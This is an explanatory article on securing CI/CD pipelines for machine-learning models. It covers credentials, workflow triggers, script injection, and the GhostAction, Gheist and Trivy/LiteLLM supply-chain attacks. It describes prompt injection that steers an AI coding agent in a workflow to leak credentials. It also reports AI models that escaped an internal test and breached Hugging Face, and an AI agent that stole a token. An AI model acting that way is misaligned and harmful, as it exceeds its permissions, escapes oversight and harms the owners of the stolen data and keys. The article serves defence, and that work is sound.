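# CI/CD Pipeline Security for Machine-Learning Models

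## What a machine-learning delivery pipeline is and what attackers want from it

A CI/CD pipeline is the set of automated jobs that test, build, store and deploy software after someone changes it. In continuous integration (CI), developers frequently merge their changes into one central repository, where automated builds and tests run. Continuous delivery (CD) then moves the result to a testing or staging environment. *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), a guide from the US security agencies NSA and CISA, uses the term "continuous deployment" for pipelines that release changes to customers automatically.

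Many machine-learning teams also practise continuous training, because a model can lose accuracy as real-world data drifts away from its training data. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes this as automatically ingesting new data, then retraining, validating and redeploying the model. A pipeline can therefore change the model customers use even when nobody has changed the code.

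To do this work, the pipeline needs permission to read the data, write the model and change the production system. An attacker who controls the pipeline can use all those permissions and ship anything under the team's name.

### Six jobs in one night

In a hypothetical example, a team maintains an image classifier that sorts a retailer's product photographs into categories. New photographs arrive all day, and the team retrains the model every night. The team's source repository contains a workflow, a file that specifies which jobs run, when, and with which permissions. An event that starts a workflow is called a trigger, and this workflow has two. A pull request (a proposed code change) starts only the test job, and a schedule starts all six jobs at 1 a.m. On a Tuesday afternoon, a developer merges a change to how the code crops photographs.

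The test job comes first. The CI/CD service starts a build agent, the machine that runs a job (GitHub calls it a runner). This agent is ephemeral, meaning that the service creates it for one job and destroys it afterwards. The job downloads the code with a short-lived repository token, a credential that the service issues for one job and that expires within minutes or hours. The team never narrowed the token's permissions, so it can write to the repository as well as read it. *Beyond the YAML File* (Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of GitHub's automation service in which 99.8% of workflows had more privilege than they needed, because of default read-write access.

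Data processing runs on another rented agent. It fetches the day's photographs from cloud storage, crops them with the new code, sends the ambiguous ones to a commercial model service for labelling, and writes the finished training set back. It needs one key for the storage and another for the model service. Both are secrets, meaning stored passwords, keys or tokens that the pipeline passes to a job. Both are also standing keys, which stay valid until someone revokes them, whether or not a job is running.

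Training needs graphics processors (GPUs), and the team owns one machine with them. The job reads the training set and writes new weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to the same storage with the same key. Nobody wipes the disk between runs, so a file left by Tuesday's job is still there for Wednesday's.

The packaging job, which also runs on a rented agent, combines the weights with the serving code in a container image, a bundle of everything a program needs to run. Any output of a pipeline, such as a package, an image or a file of weights, is called an artifact. The job saves time by reusing files from a build cache. This makes cache poisoning possible, in which an attacker plants files in the cache so that a later, trusted job runs them.

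The upload step sends the image to a registry, which stores artifacts and serves them to users and production systems. The job authenticates with a long-lived registry key and tags the image "latest". A tag is a readable name that its owner can usually move to different content, whereas a digest is a cryptographic hash of the content and so always identifies the same artifact. This company's production systems fetch the image by tag.

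The run ends with deployment, when the pipeline instructs the production servers to fetch the new image. The account or role a pipeline uses to change production is its deployment identity. Cloud providers let a team restrict such a role with a trust policy, which determines who may assume it, and a permission policy, which determines what it may do. This team has written neither policy, and its pipeline still uses a cloud administrator's key that someone pasted in during the project's first week because it worked.

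The table ranks the credentials by how far a thief could get with each, 1 being the furthest. Every job also receives a repository token to download the code. The table lists this token once.

| Job | Machine | Credentials (rank) | What the job may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Rented, ephemeral | Repository token, short-lived (2) | Code in the repository |
| Data processing | Rented, ephemeral | Storage key, standing (4); model-service key, standing (5) | Training set; the bill for the model service |
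| Training | Team's own GPU machine, reused | Storage key, standing (4) | Weights; files that stay on the disk |
| Packaging | Rented, ephemeral | Storage key, standing (4) | Container image; build cache |
| Upload | Rented, ephemeral | Registry key, standing (3) | Stored images and their tags |
| Deployment | Rented, ephemeral | Cloud administrator key, standing (1) | Everything in the cloud account |

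The administrator key ranks first because it gives access to production, the photographs, the weights and usually the logs that would record the theft, and because its holder can create more keys. The repository token ranks second, even though it expires quickly. A thief who uses it to rewrite the deployment script will have the administrator key after the next run, unless a rule on the main branch blocks the change or someone notices the commit. With the registry key, a thief can put a different image behind "latest" and wait for production to fetch it. With the storage key, a thief can copy the data and weights or quietly change them. Theft of the model-service key mostly costs the company money. A company whose weights are its main asset might reasonably rank the storage key above the registry key.

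### Filling in the table for a real pipeline

Workflow files are the obvious place to start, but Khatami and colleagues, who collected 258,300 run records from GitHub, found that these files don't show which workflows teams have disabled or never use. The run records also show what started each run. In one code-editor extension's repository, a schedule started 878 of the 1,000 runs they collected. The table should include workflows from both the files and the run records, because an enabled workflow that nobody has run for a year can still have access to secrets.

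It helps to record, for each job, who owns the machine, whether its disk survives the job, and which credentials the job can read, which may be many more than it needs. GitLab's *CISAの新サイバー戦略が、ソフトウェア開発に求めるもの* (2026) points out that on GitLab, another CI/CD service, every job in a pipeline can by default read the secrets that a team stores as CI/CD variables. Under that default, the classifier team's test job could read the administrator key, and all six rows of the table would have the same entry in the third column. The machine itself is also worth checking, because keys collect in home directories and cloud providers can attach a role to a server.

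In May 2026, CISA issued a list for teams recovering from a breach that also serves as a checklist of what attackers want from a pipeline. According to TechRadar's *CISA warns that Nx Console and GitHub repositories abused* (2026), it covers API keys, credentials for the three big cloud providers, SSH keys, tokens for code hosts such as GitHub and GitLab, and tokens for Docker, npm, PyPI, Vault, Terraform and Kubernetes.

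A credential's permission policy determines what it can change, so a key called "deploy" may be able to delete the training data. It also helps to record when each credential expires and who can revoke it. A team can rank its credentials by asking what an outsider could do with each one immediately, and what else that outsider would have after the next scheduled run. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes a more formal version of this exercise. STRIDE is a checklist of six threats (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege), and the paper maps the threats identified to controls from published standards.

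### Five targets, each a way to the next

*Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), published by the US standards institute NIST, lists source code, credentials, sensitive data, internal operations and build systems among the assets attackers go after. Five targets matter most for a model on its way to production.

The source repository contains the code and the workflow files, so anyone with write access to it can decide what the jobs do. Pipeline credentials are the secrets and tokens in the table. Build agents are worth attacking because a running job holds readable credentials in memory, even where the service masks them in the logs. Registries matter because other machines run what they serve. Deployment identities can change production directly.

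Suppose a thief obtains a developer's password and uses it to add a few lines to the classifier team's upload script. When the build agent runs the script at 1 a.m., those lines copy the registry key to the thief's server. The thief can then replace the image tagged "latest" at any time, even if the team reverts the commit the next morning, because reverting a commit does not revoke the key. When production fetches the replaced image, it runs the thief's code with access to whatever identity the servers use. The thief doesn't need a software flaw for any of these steps, because each relies on a permission the team granted.

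Attackers also move from a registry or a shared tool into other people's build agents. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP stole a token through a misconfigured workflow in the security scanner Trivy and moved the tags of Trivy's pipeline components to malicious commits. The group then read secrets from the memory of build agents that used those tags, and reached LiteLLM, a Python package for calling model services. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that build agents were 59% of the machines hit in one early wave of worm attacks.

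### What machine learning changes

The classifier's pipeline is much like a web shop's until it reaches the training machine. GPUs are expensive even when idle, and large datasets take a long time to copy, so teams have good reason to keep one machine, with its data on the local disk, and use it for everything. This makes the machine a long-lived build agent, where a malicious job can still be there when the next one runs. GPUs also need drivers and firmware that add to the attack surface, as eight national cyber agencies point out in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published by New Zealand's NCSC in March 2026.

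In some common formats, a saved model file can contain code that runs when someone loads it. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file executes them. The agencies' guide cites 2025 research in which malicious model files kept reaching popular sharing platforms undetected by security checks. If the classifier team starts training from a downloaded model, code in a malicious file would run on the GPU machine with access to the storage key. Datasets carry a similar risk when the processing software executes scripts or settings that come with the data. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners recommend formats that hold weights but no executable code, and they see few significant downsides to them.

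Tampering with weights is harder to notice than tampering with code, because nobody can tell what a changed weight does by reading it, as an engineer can with a changed line in a script. For ordinary software, a team can sometimes rebuild the program from source and compare digests. Retraining a model with the same code and photographs often gives slightly different weights, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. OpenSSF lists reproducibility among the open challenges. Accuracy tests catch some tampering but are weak against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on chosen inputs while it performs normally on everything else. The classifier team's nightly test would probably pass a model with a backdoor.

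Weights are also worth stealing, because anyone who copies the weights file can run the model without paying for the data collection and training that produced it.

Attackers also want the key to the model service. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thieves like these keys because many providers don't cap an account's usage and send the bill at the end of a cycle. The owner may learn of the theft only after the thief has run up a very large charge.

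### What attackers are after

Attackers most often want more credentials. TechRadar reported that in the Megalodon campaign, which prompted part of CISA's May 2026 warning, attackers inserted malicious workflows into GitHub repositories to collect pipeline secrets, cloud credentials and tokens. The security company CloudSEK, which Business Standard quoted in August 2026, observed that a malicious package can disappear in minutes while the credentials it copied may work for weeks or months. The main attraction of OpenID Connect (OIDC) is that it reduces this risk by letting a pipeline job prove its identity to another service without a stored secret.

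Reselling model access, which Unit 42 calls token jacking, is newer. Thieves route stolen keys through intermediaries known as transfer stations, which resell the access, often at a steep discount. Business Standard reports that Unit 42 found companies that had lost millions of dollars before anyone discovered the theft. Raj Shastrakar, who heads Unit 42 in India, blames the generous spending limits and broad permissions that companies give developers to encourage experiments. Losing a key that can create more keys is much worse than losing one that can only send requests.

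Other attackers want to use the pipeline to distribute malware. The ChainDrop worm of August 2026 began with one maintainer's GitHub account and put 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages on npm, the public JavaScript registry, in under four hours, according to *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* by StepSecurity, which sells pipeline monitoring. The projects' own workflows uploaded the first eleven packages through trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts a token issued through OIDC to a named workflow. Those packages had valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the build service, source and workflow that produced an artifact. They also met a high level of SLSA, a public specification that grades how well a build process resists tampering. The attestations were accurate because the right workflow had built the packages, but the attackers had already altered the source.

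There is little public evidence of attackers stealing or altering weights, and a confirmed case carried out through a pipeline is hard to find. The closest is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. A malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing machine, and the intruder harvested cloud credentials there and moved into other internal clusters, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* (2026). The company found no tampering with public models. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped an internal test, and they took three partial datasets of benchmark answers, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The case shows that an intruder can use a dataset to reach cloud credentials, which a thief of weights would also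 want, but it doesn't show how often attackers do this to steal weights.

### The public guidance

Three documents are common references for pipeline security, and none has had a new edition. The Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks, published in October 2022 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security checklists, lists the ways pipelines fail, including poisoned pipeline execution (an attacker changes what a job runs) and insufficient credential hygiene. In NIST SP 800-204D, finalised in February 2024, Chandramouli and colleagues ask teams to define roles and granular authorisations for each task before they switch a pipeline on. NSA and CISA emphasise fewer long-term credentials, a second reviewer for every code change, and separation of duties, since developers who commit code don't need to alter the build environment, nor do build engineers need to write to the source.

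Newer documents supplement these guides. Kerman, Ogata and colleagues (2026) began a rolling NIST document in March 2026 that demonstrates secure pipelines on commercial products, with Microsoft Azure as the first example. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page lists a draft version 1.2 from December 2025 and a 2024 companion, SP 800-218A, for generative AI models. The older pipeline guides contain little about models; SP 800-204D mentions model registries in a table note. The agencies' 2026 guide covers model files and poisoned data well but leaves workflows and build agents largely to general security advice. The classifier team would therefore have to read both the pipeline guides and the AI guidance.

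## Controlling who can change or start a workflow

An outsider can take over a workflow in two ways. One is to steal the account of someone with write access to the repository and commit a new workflow that collects the secrets. The other, which doesn't require write access, is to send the project input that an existing workflow runs, such as a pull request or an issue title. The classifier team keeps its repository private, so stolen accounts are its main worry. Open-source projects and companies that publish some of their machine-learning code face both risks.

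### Whose code runs, and with whose permissions

Suppose the classifier team releases its photograph-cropping code as a free library. A stranger makes a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository, changes a few lines and opens a pull request. The team wants the tests to run before anyone reads the change, so its build agent has to run the stranger's code.

GitHub's ordinary trigger for testing a stranger's changes, `pull_request`, is fairly safe. GitHub merges the changes with the current code in a temporary commit and takes everything from that commit, including the workflow file, so the stranger can rewrite the tests or even the workflow. But the job gets a read-only repository token and none of the project's secrets. If it runs on an ephemeral build agent with no access to internal networks, a malicious change can do little more than waste computing time.

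Some jobs can't run under those limits. Adding a label to the pull request requires a token with write access, and a coverage report may need packages from a private registry. GitHub created a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, for such jobs. It uses the workflow file from the project's default branch, where the stranger can't edit it. The job runs with the project's token and secrets and can access the default branch's cache (GitHub, 2026).

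| | `pull_request` from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | Stranger's version | Project's version |
| Code the job downloads by default | Stranger's, merged with the project's | Project's |
| Repository token | Read-only | Whatever the project allows, often read-write |
| Secrets | None | The project's |
| Default branch's cache | Read only | Read and write |

A `pull_request_target` job that only reads the pull request's number and adds a label runs no outside code. The job becomes dangerous when someone adds a step that downloads an outside contributor's branch to test the change. Any later command that builds, installs or tests the branch can then run the contributor's code with access to the project's secrets. Developers call this a "pwn request". The command can look harmless in review, but installing a Python package may run its setup script, and test runners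 load configuration files from the folder they are testing.

In June 2026 GitHub changed `actions/checkout`, the component that most workflows use to download code. Version 7 blocks fetching a fork's pull request under `pull_request_target`. It also blocks this under `workflow_run`, which starts one workflow after another finishes, if a pull request started the first workflow. GitHub said it would add the block to older supported versions too. Workflows that use a moving tag such as `v4` would get it automatically, but teams that pinned the component to an exact commit would have to upgrade by hand.

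The change stops only the most common form of the mistake. A workflow can still download the stranger's code if it uses an ordinary git command or if a comment on an issue started it, and GitHub warns that both remain dangerous. A project that needs the old behaviour can turn off the refusal with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

It's usually safer to split the work between two workflows. The first tests the stranger's code under `pull_request`, without secrets, and saves the results as a file. The second, which is privileged, reads the file and posts a comment. This takes longer to set up, and the second workflow has to treat the file as untrusted data, since the stranger's code produced it.

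### Titles and branch names that become commands

A stranger can sometimes run commands in a workflow that never downloads the stranger's code. Many workflow steps are short shell scripts, which can contain placeholders for details of the event, such as a pull request's title. GitHub replaces each placeholder with the actual text before the shell reads the script, so the shell processes outside text as part of the script. This makes script injection possible. For example, if a step prints the title between quotation marks, a title that contains a quotation mark can end the printed text early, and the shell will treat the rest as a command.

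Branch names carry the same risk. Git forbids spaces in them but allows dollar signs, semicolons and parentheses, all of which have special meanings in a shell. Outsiders also control the text of issue descriptions, comments and commit messages.

The harm an injected command can do depends on the workflow's trigger. Under `pull_request` from a fork, the command gains a stranger little, because the stranger's code already runs there with the same low privileges. Under `pull_request_target`, or in a workflow that starts when someone opens an issue, the command runs with the project's secrets. The new version of `actions/checkout` doesn't help, because the attack involves no checkout.

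An easy fix is to put the title into an environment variable and have the script read the variable inside quotation marks, so that the shell treats any title as data. The fix fails if the script later passes the title to another program that interprets it as code. Attackers do look for weakly configured workflows. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an OpenSSF advisory published in March, warned of attacks already under way.

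### GhostAction

An attacker with a stolen account doesn't have to find a mistake in any workflow. GitGuardian (2025) discovered the GhostAction campaign on 5 September 2025 while investigating FastUUID, a Python package that LiteLLM depends on. Three days earlier, someone using a maintainer's account had added a workflow called "Github Actions Security", whose only job sent the project's PyPI token to an outside server.

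The attackers had first read each project's real workflow files, which list secrets by name but don't show their values. They then wrote a workflow that requested those secrets by name. GitHub supplied the values when the workflow ran, just as it did for the real one.

GitGuardian searched its records of public commits and found 327 compromised users, 817 affected repositories and 3,325 leaked secrets. Owners had reverted the change in 100 of the repositories before GitGuardian began warning them. Some of the developers it contacted confirmed that attackers were using their AWS keys and database credentials. GitGuardian considered 24 npm and PyPI packages at risk of malicious releases, but PyPI (2025) cancelled the affected tokens and saw no sign that the attackers had used them on PyPI. GitGuardian could not establish how the attackers had got into the accounts.

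A new wave began on 31 August 2026. By the end of September, GitGuardian had counted 772 affected repositories, in which the malicious workflows targeted 2,577 secrets. It counted 499 executed runs and confirmed that 26 secrets, or 1% of those targeted, had been stolen. According to the Spanish-language technology site Enter.co, those 26 came from 13 repositories, or 1.7% of those affected.

On 28 July 2026, GitHub introduced a control for public repositories. GitHub now holds workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them (GitHub, 2026). Approval requires a logged-in web session, so a thief who has only an access token can't give it, but one who has also copied the victim's browser session might be able to.

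Enter.co reports that GitHub's approval controls stopped most of the activity in August and September. The totals are consistent with a substantial effect. There were only 499 runs across 772 repositories, so at least 273 repositories (35%) had none. But approval can't explain why the runs that did execute led to so few confirmed thefts. Many of the named secrets may no longer have existed, the runs may have failed before they sent anything, or the thefts may have left no trace that GitGuardian could find. The totals aren't enough to tell which. The 26 secrets are a minimum, and the figures don't show that approval prevents 99% of theft.

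Many owners seem not to have noticed the attack. By 5 October, they had cleaned up 124 of the 772 repositories (16%). In 92 cases, the attackers redirected a workflow that they had planted in 2025 and nobody had deleted.

The largest wave came on 8 and 9 October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026), the attackers first sent the workflow to 160 earlier victims and, 20 minutes later, to 28,000 new repositories. Because people can often write to other people's projects, about 1,900 stolen accounts gave access to the repositories of some 3,000 users and organisations. One of these repositories was an Uber project whose original author still had write access. Even repositories untouched for a decade received the workflow (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), which suggests that the attackers' software went through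 every repository each account could access.

That would also explain why the October workflows sought only 3,174 secrets, about one for every ten repositories. Nobody has published how many they obtained. The workflows also searched each repository's full history for cloud and AI-service keys, so they could find a key that a developer had deleted from the code months earlier, and it would still work if nobody had revoked it.

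### Where the approval hold failed

The hold was already in force when the October wave began, but the security company Socket found that the malicious workflow had run in affected repositories. GitHub began to block that workflow on 9 October, and attackers stole nothing in further waves on the 10th and 12th, according to GitGuardian. The most likely explanation is that GitHub's system didn't detect the new workflow, or didn't detect it everywhere, until the attack was under way. GitHub's announcement gives no criteria for what counts as potentially malicious, so a project can't predict which attacks the hold will catch.

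The hold worked much better against Gheist, a separate campaign that McCarthy and Ramati tracked from mid-September for the security company Wiz (*Gheist*, 2026). Gheist used stolen tokens to create a new branch in every repository it could reach and add a workflow that printed the secrets into the run's log. It then downloaded the log through GitHub and deleted the run. The researchers recovered more than 13,500 of these branches from over 850 accounts. Every public run they checked had been held for approval and never approved.

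The hold did not protect private repositories, because it covers only public ones on github.com. Audit logs showed that the planted workflows ran to completion in private repositories. At some companies, the attackers copied the private code first, and within hours someone was using the company's cloud credentials to list the secrets it stored in AWS. The classifier team would be highly vulnerable to this attack because it has a private repository and an administrator key.

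Gheist also got around two common security measures. GitHub hides secrets in logs by looking for their exact values, so the attackers had the workflow print them in a different encoding. The secrets left through GitHub's own service, so blocking connections to unknown servers would not have stopped the theft. Defenders can instead look for branches whose only change is a new workflow file, and for cloud logins by workflows running on branches that nobody on the team created.

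### AI coding agents inside workflows

Some projects now run an AI coding agent inside a workflow to sort new issues or review pull requests. The agent is a language model with tools, which may include reading files, running commands and posting comments. It chooses which tools to use based on the issue or proposed change, so anyone who can open an issue can supply input to a program that runs with the workflow's credentials.

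This exposes the workflow to prompt injection, in which someone writes text that gets a language model to follow their instructions instead of its operator's. Prompt injection resembles script injection but is harder to fix, because a coding agent has to interpret a title to do its job, while a shell script can treat the title as data. Microsoft (2026) attributes the problem to running coding agents, which can treat ordinary language as instructions, in workflows that GitHub designed for deterministic tasks such as running tests.

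Microsoft's example is a vulnerability involving the file-reading tool in the GitHub version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An attacker who could influence the coding agent might be able to steer it towards sensitive files on the build agent, including files that contain credentials. Even a coding agent that can't run commands or change code could then reveal those credentials if it can post public comments.

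The earlier defences don't work well against this attack. The attacker leaves the workflow file alone and may never submit any code, so there is little for the new checkout rule or a code reviewer to catch. A project can let only its own members start the coding agent, but then the agent no longer sorts strangers' issues, which may have been the reason for installing it. Even then, a member can ask the agent to review a stranger's pull request that contains hidden instructions.

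A more reliable defense is to assume that the coding agent will sometimes obey an attacker and to limit what it can do. Its job can have a read-only token and no secret except the model-service key, and a separate job can check its output before posting anything. This is less convenient because the agent can no longer make and merge fixes by itself. The model-service key remains exposed, so it needs a low spending limit.

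### Read-only tokens first

Making the default repository token read-only is a good first step because it takes only a few minutes. GitHub made read-only the default for new organisations in 2023, but older ones keep the read-write default until an administrator changes it. After the change, a workflow that publishes a release or comments on a pull request has to request write access explicitly. Some jobs will break for an afternoon or so while the team finds out which workflows need it.

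The setting reduces the damage when an outsider gets code into an existing workflow, because a read-only token can't change the scripts the workflow calls, including the classifier team's deployment script. A token with write access can change those scripts, even though GitHub never allows a job's own token to edit workflow files.

Restricting the token's default permissions does almost nothing against someone who can write a new workflow, because the workflow file can request more access. It also doesn't protect secrets. The Gheist workflow gave its own token no permissions and still printed every secret, because GitHub controls the token and the secrets separately.

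### Approval for outside contributors

In 2021, GitHub began requiring a maintainer's approval before workflows run on a first-time contributor's pull request (GitHub, 2021). A project can extend the requirement to everyone outside the team. Maintainers then have to read each change before the tests run, including any edits to the workflow and build scripts, and contributors may wait days for a result. On a busy project, maintainers will start clicking "Approve and run" without reading the changes.

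The default setting is weak because contributors become trusted once the project has accepted a single change from them. Security researchers who demonstrated an attack on PyTorch, the machine-learning library, became trusted contributors by fixing a typo. Projects that run their own build agents have the most reason to choose the stricter setting.

Workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` also start without approval. A maintainer who sees the approval button on other pull requests could easily assume that it covers everything. Approval doesn't stop attackers who use accounts stolen from project members either, since GitHub treats them as members.

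### Protected branches and workflow files

Branch protection is a set of rules about what may enter a branch. A typical rule for the main branch requires a pull request, a second person's approval and passing tests. A team can also name the people who must approve any change to the workflow folder. Socket found the GhostAction workflow on the default branches of the repositories it examined. A rule requiring a second person's approval would normally have stopped the commit there. Waiting for approval delays changes, and a project with a single maintainer has no second person to give it.

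Protecting the main branch isn't enough, because GitHub normally runs the workflow file from the commit that started the run. An attacker with a developer's stolen token can create a new branch, add a workflow there and have it run immediately, which is how Gheist worked. Nobody has to approve the change, because it never enters the main branch.

The classifier team can stop this by moving the administrator key out of the repository's general secrets and into a GitHub "environment", a named group of secrets with its own access rules. If the environment accepts jobs only from the main branch, a workflow on any other branch can't get the key. The thief then has to get a change past a reviewer or steal an account that can change the rules. An environment without such a rule gives little protection, because Gheist listed each repository's environments and requested their secrets too. The main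 drawback is that developers can no longer test deployments from their own branches.

Teams can also easily restrict access tokens. A GitHub personal access token can change workflow files only if its owner has granted it that permission, which most developers' scripts don't need. However, someone who steals a token without that permission can still change ordinary code, and the existing workflows will run that code.

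By default, everyone who can write to a GitHub repository can also start its workflows. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a public preview of workflow execution protections, which let administrators list the people and automated accounts that may start workflows and the events that may trigger them. GitHub checks the list before each run. A company can use these protections to let a new contractor or a coding agent such as GitHub's Copilot write code without letting them run it in the pipeline. It can also ban `pull_request_target` across all its repositories, which is much easier than checking every file.

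The rules can break workflows that people depend on, so GitHub provides a trial mode that shows what a rule would have blocked. The rules also can't distinguish a permitted person from someone using that person's stolen account. Permitting fewer people leaves fewer accounts worth stealing, but those people will spend more of their time starting jobs for everyone else.

Branch rules can fail because repository owners can often override them. In the wfx-loot campaign of November 2026, attackers instead forged passing test results to satisfy the rules, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026).

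### Scanning workflow files

Scanners read workflow files and report risky patterns, such as a title inserted into a script or a `pull_request_target` job that downloads a fork. They are most useful when they run on every proposed change, so the author can fix a problem while the change is fresh. They come last because somebody still has to fix the problems they find.

The number of warnings a scanner gives is a poor measure of danger. The free scanner zizmor, for example, has a check for workflows without a name, which it shows only in its strictest mode because a missing name has no real effect on security. Serious-looking warnings also need investigation, because a workflow that downloads a stranger's code is exploitable only if a stranger can start it, a later step runs the code, and the job can reach something of value. A scanner can detect from the file, at least in part, whether a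 later step runs the code. The other two conditions may depend on the repository's settings: whether it is public, what its default token can do and which secrets still exist. Surveys that count flagged files therefore tend to overstate how many projects an attacker could break into.

Scanners also miss some dangerous workflows. The dangerous command may be in a separate script that the workflow calls. Fixing a workflow on the main branch can leave the old version on release branches, where a scan of the main branch won't find it. A scanner that checks only pull requests won't detect an attacker who pushes a new branch and deletes it within a minute.

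Running a scanner in the pipeline also adds another piece of outside software that attackers can compromise, as TeamPCP did with Trivy.

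## Controlling third-party code that runs in the pipeline

Suppose the classifier team adds a scanner to its packaging job to check the container image for known flaws before the upload. The scanner only needs to read the image. But CI/CD services generally give every program in a job the same permissions, so the scanner can also read the storage key and everything else the job can read. The same applies to a plug-in that posts comments and to every Python package the job installs, including indirect dependencies.

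TeamPCP put malware into Trivy, which Aqua Security maintains. On GitHub's own Linux build agents, any program can become administrator without a password, and this let the malware read a job's secrets from memory. On machines that companies ran themselves, the malware searched more than 50 places for saved keys, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

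### A moved tag and an unchanged workflow

GitHub calls a reusable workflow component an action. A workflow refers to an action by its repository and a version, usually a tag such as `v3`, and GitHub looks up the tag every time the workflow runs. If someone with write access to the action's repository moves `v3` to a different commit, every workflow that uses `v3` runs the new code. The workflow file stays the same, so teams using the action have no change to review.

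Attackers often move the tag to an imposter commit, which GitHub serves under a trusted repository's name even though it is on none of that repository's branches. The Hacker News describes a form in which the commit exists only in a fork the attacker controls. GitHub stores forks together with the original repository, so it can serve the commit when someone requests it from the original. Branch protection doesn't help because the commit never enters any of the original's branches.

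In Trivy's case, the attackers made a separate commit for each tag. They took the newest code, replaced one script, and copied the author, dates and message from the commit that the tag had previously pointed to. At a glance, each commit looked like an ordinary release from 2021 or 2022. But the forgeries lacked the GitHub signatures of the original commits, and a commit dated 2021 had a parent dated March 2026.

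### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The chain began with the theft of Trivy's token in late February 2026. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw and says TeamPCP later used the access that remained. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) describes the agent as part of TeamPCP's own campaign.

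At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags of `trivy-action`, which runs the scanner in a workflow, and all seven tags of `setup-trivy`, which installs it. (Aqua Security's account also gives the `trivy-action` figure as 75.) The new script stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

The attackers also published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* explains that the attackers made Trivy's release workflow use an imposter commit of `actions/checkout`, which added malicious source files during the build. Those files never entered Trivy's repository, so Homebrew, which compiles Trivy from the repository's source, produced a clean program.

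LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline as a security check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, believe that during a scan a compromised copy of Trivy read the standing keys for publishing to PyPI and container registries. In *Security Townhall Updates*, they blame three weaknesses: every step shared one environment, that environment held the keys, and nobody had pinned Trivy to a specific version. Boost Security found that the job had access to more than 230 secrets.

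On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen PyPI credentials to upload two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed LiteLLM's release process and added no matching tags on GitHub.

LiteLLM says its publishing token was stolen on CircleCI, a CI/CD service, while Snyk places the theft on a GitHub Actions build agent. Boost Security's findings support LiteLLM's account. It found the Trivy job in the CircleCI configuration file and no use of `trivy-action` in LiteLLM's GitHub workflows. CircleCI's *Reminder* (2026) reports no sign of a breach in the service's infrastructure, which fits a theft by a program that LiteLLM had chosen to run.

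It is still unclear how the malicious Trivy scanner reached LiteLLM. The CircleCI job installed Trivy with apt, a Linux package installer, and every log that Boost Security sampled from 19 to 24 March shows the clean version, 0.69.3. Another job or a developer's computer could have downloaded a malicious copy from GitHub or used a Docker image that contained one. LiteLLM is probably right to blame Trivy, but the evidence doesn't show which machine leaked the token.

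### Two and a half hours on PyPI

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the packages were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, and many later reports repeat this figure. Snyk puts the time at about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 79 minutes before anyone reported the malware. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the records. The 40-minute figure would also put the quarantine at about 11:19 UTC, before the first warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48.

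The attackers controlled Dholakia's GitHub account and used it to close that warning an hour later. They also buried it under 293 generic comments, such as thanks for a helpful tip, most of them apparently from stolen developer accounts. A team that checked the project's page that afternoon could easily have thought the problem was already dealt with.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions and estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version. Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads, but over only 46 minutes (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*). Neither figure is the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day.

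### A startup file that needs no import

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program imported that part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added the file `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes the `.pth` files in its package folder whenever it starts. These files mainly tell Python where else to look for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import".

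On a machine with LiteLLM 1.82.8 installed, the malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started, including the package installer pip. In a pipeline, a build step unrelated to LiteLLM could trigger it. A team that searched only its own code for "litellm" might have concluded that it was safe, even if an agent framework had installed the package.

According to Snyk, the developer Callum McMahon discovered the malware because a mistake in it caused a crash. McMahon was testing a plug-in that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware started a second Python process, which processed the same startup file and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. McMahon traced the crash to that file and published the finding.

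LiteLLM says the compromise didn't affect people who ran its official container image, because the image's build pins its dependencies to exact versions in a requirements file and doesn't use the compromised PyPI packages. Using a container was not enough protection in itself, since anyone who built their own image that morning with an unpinned install of LiteLLM could have included the malware.

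### Estimates of the damage

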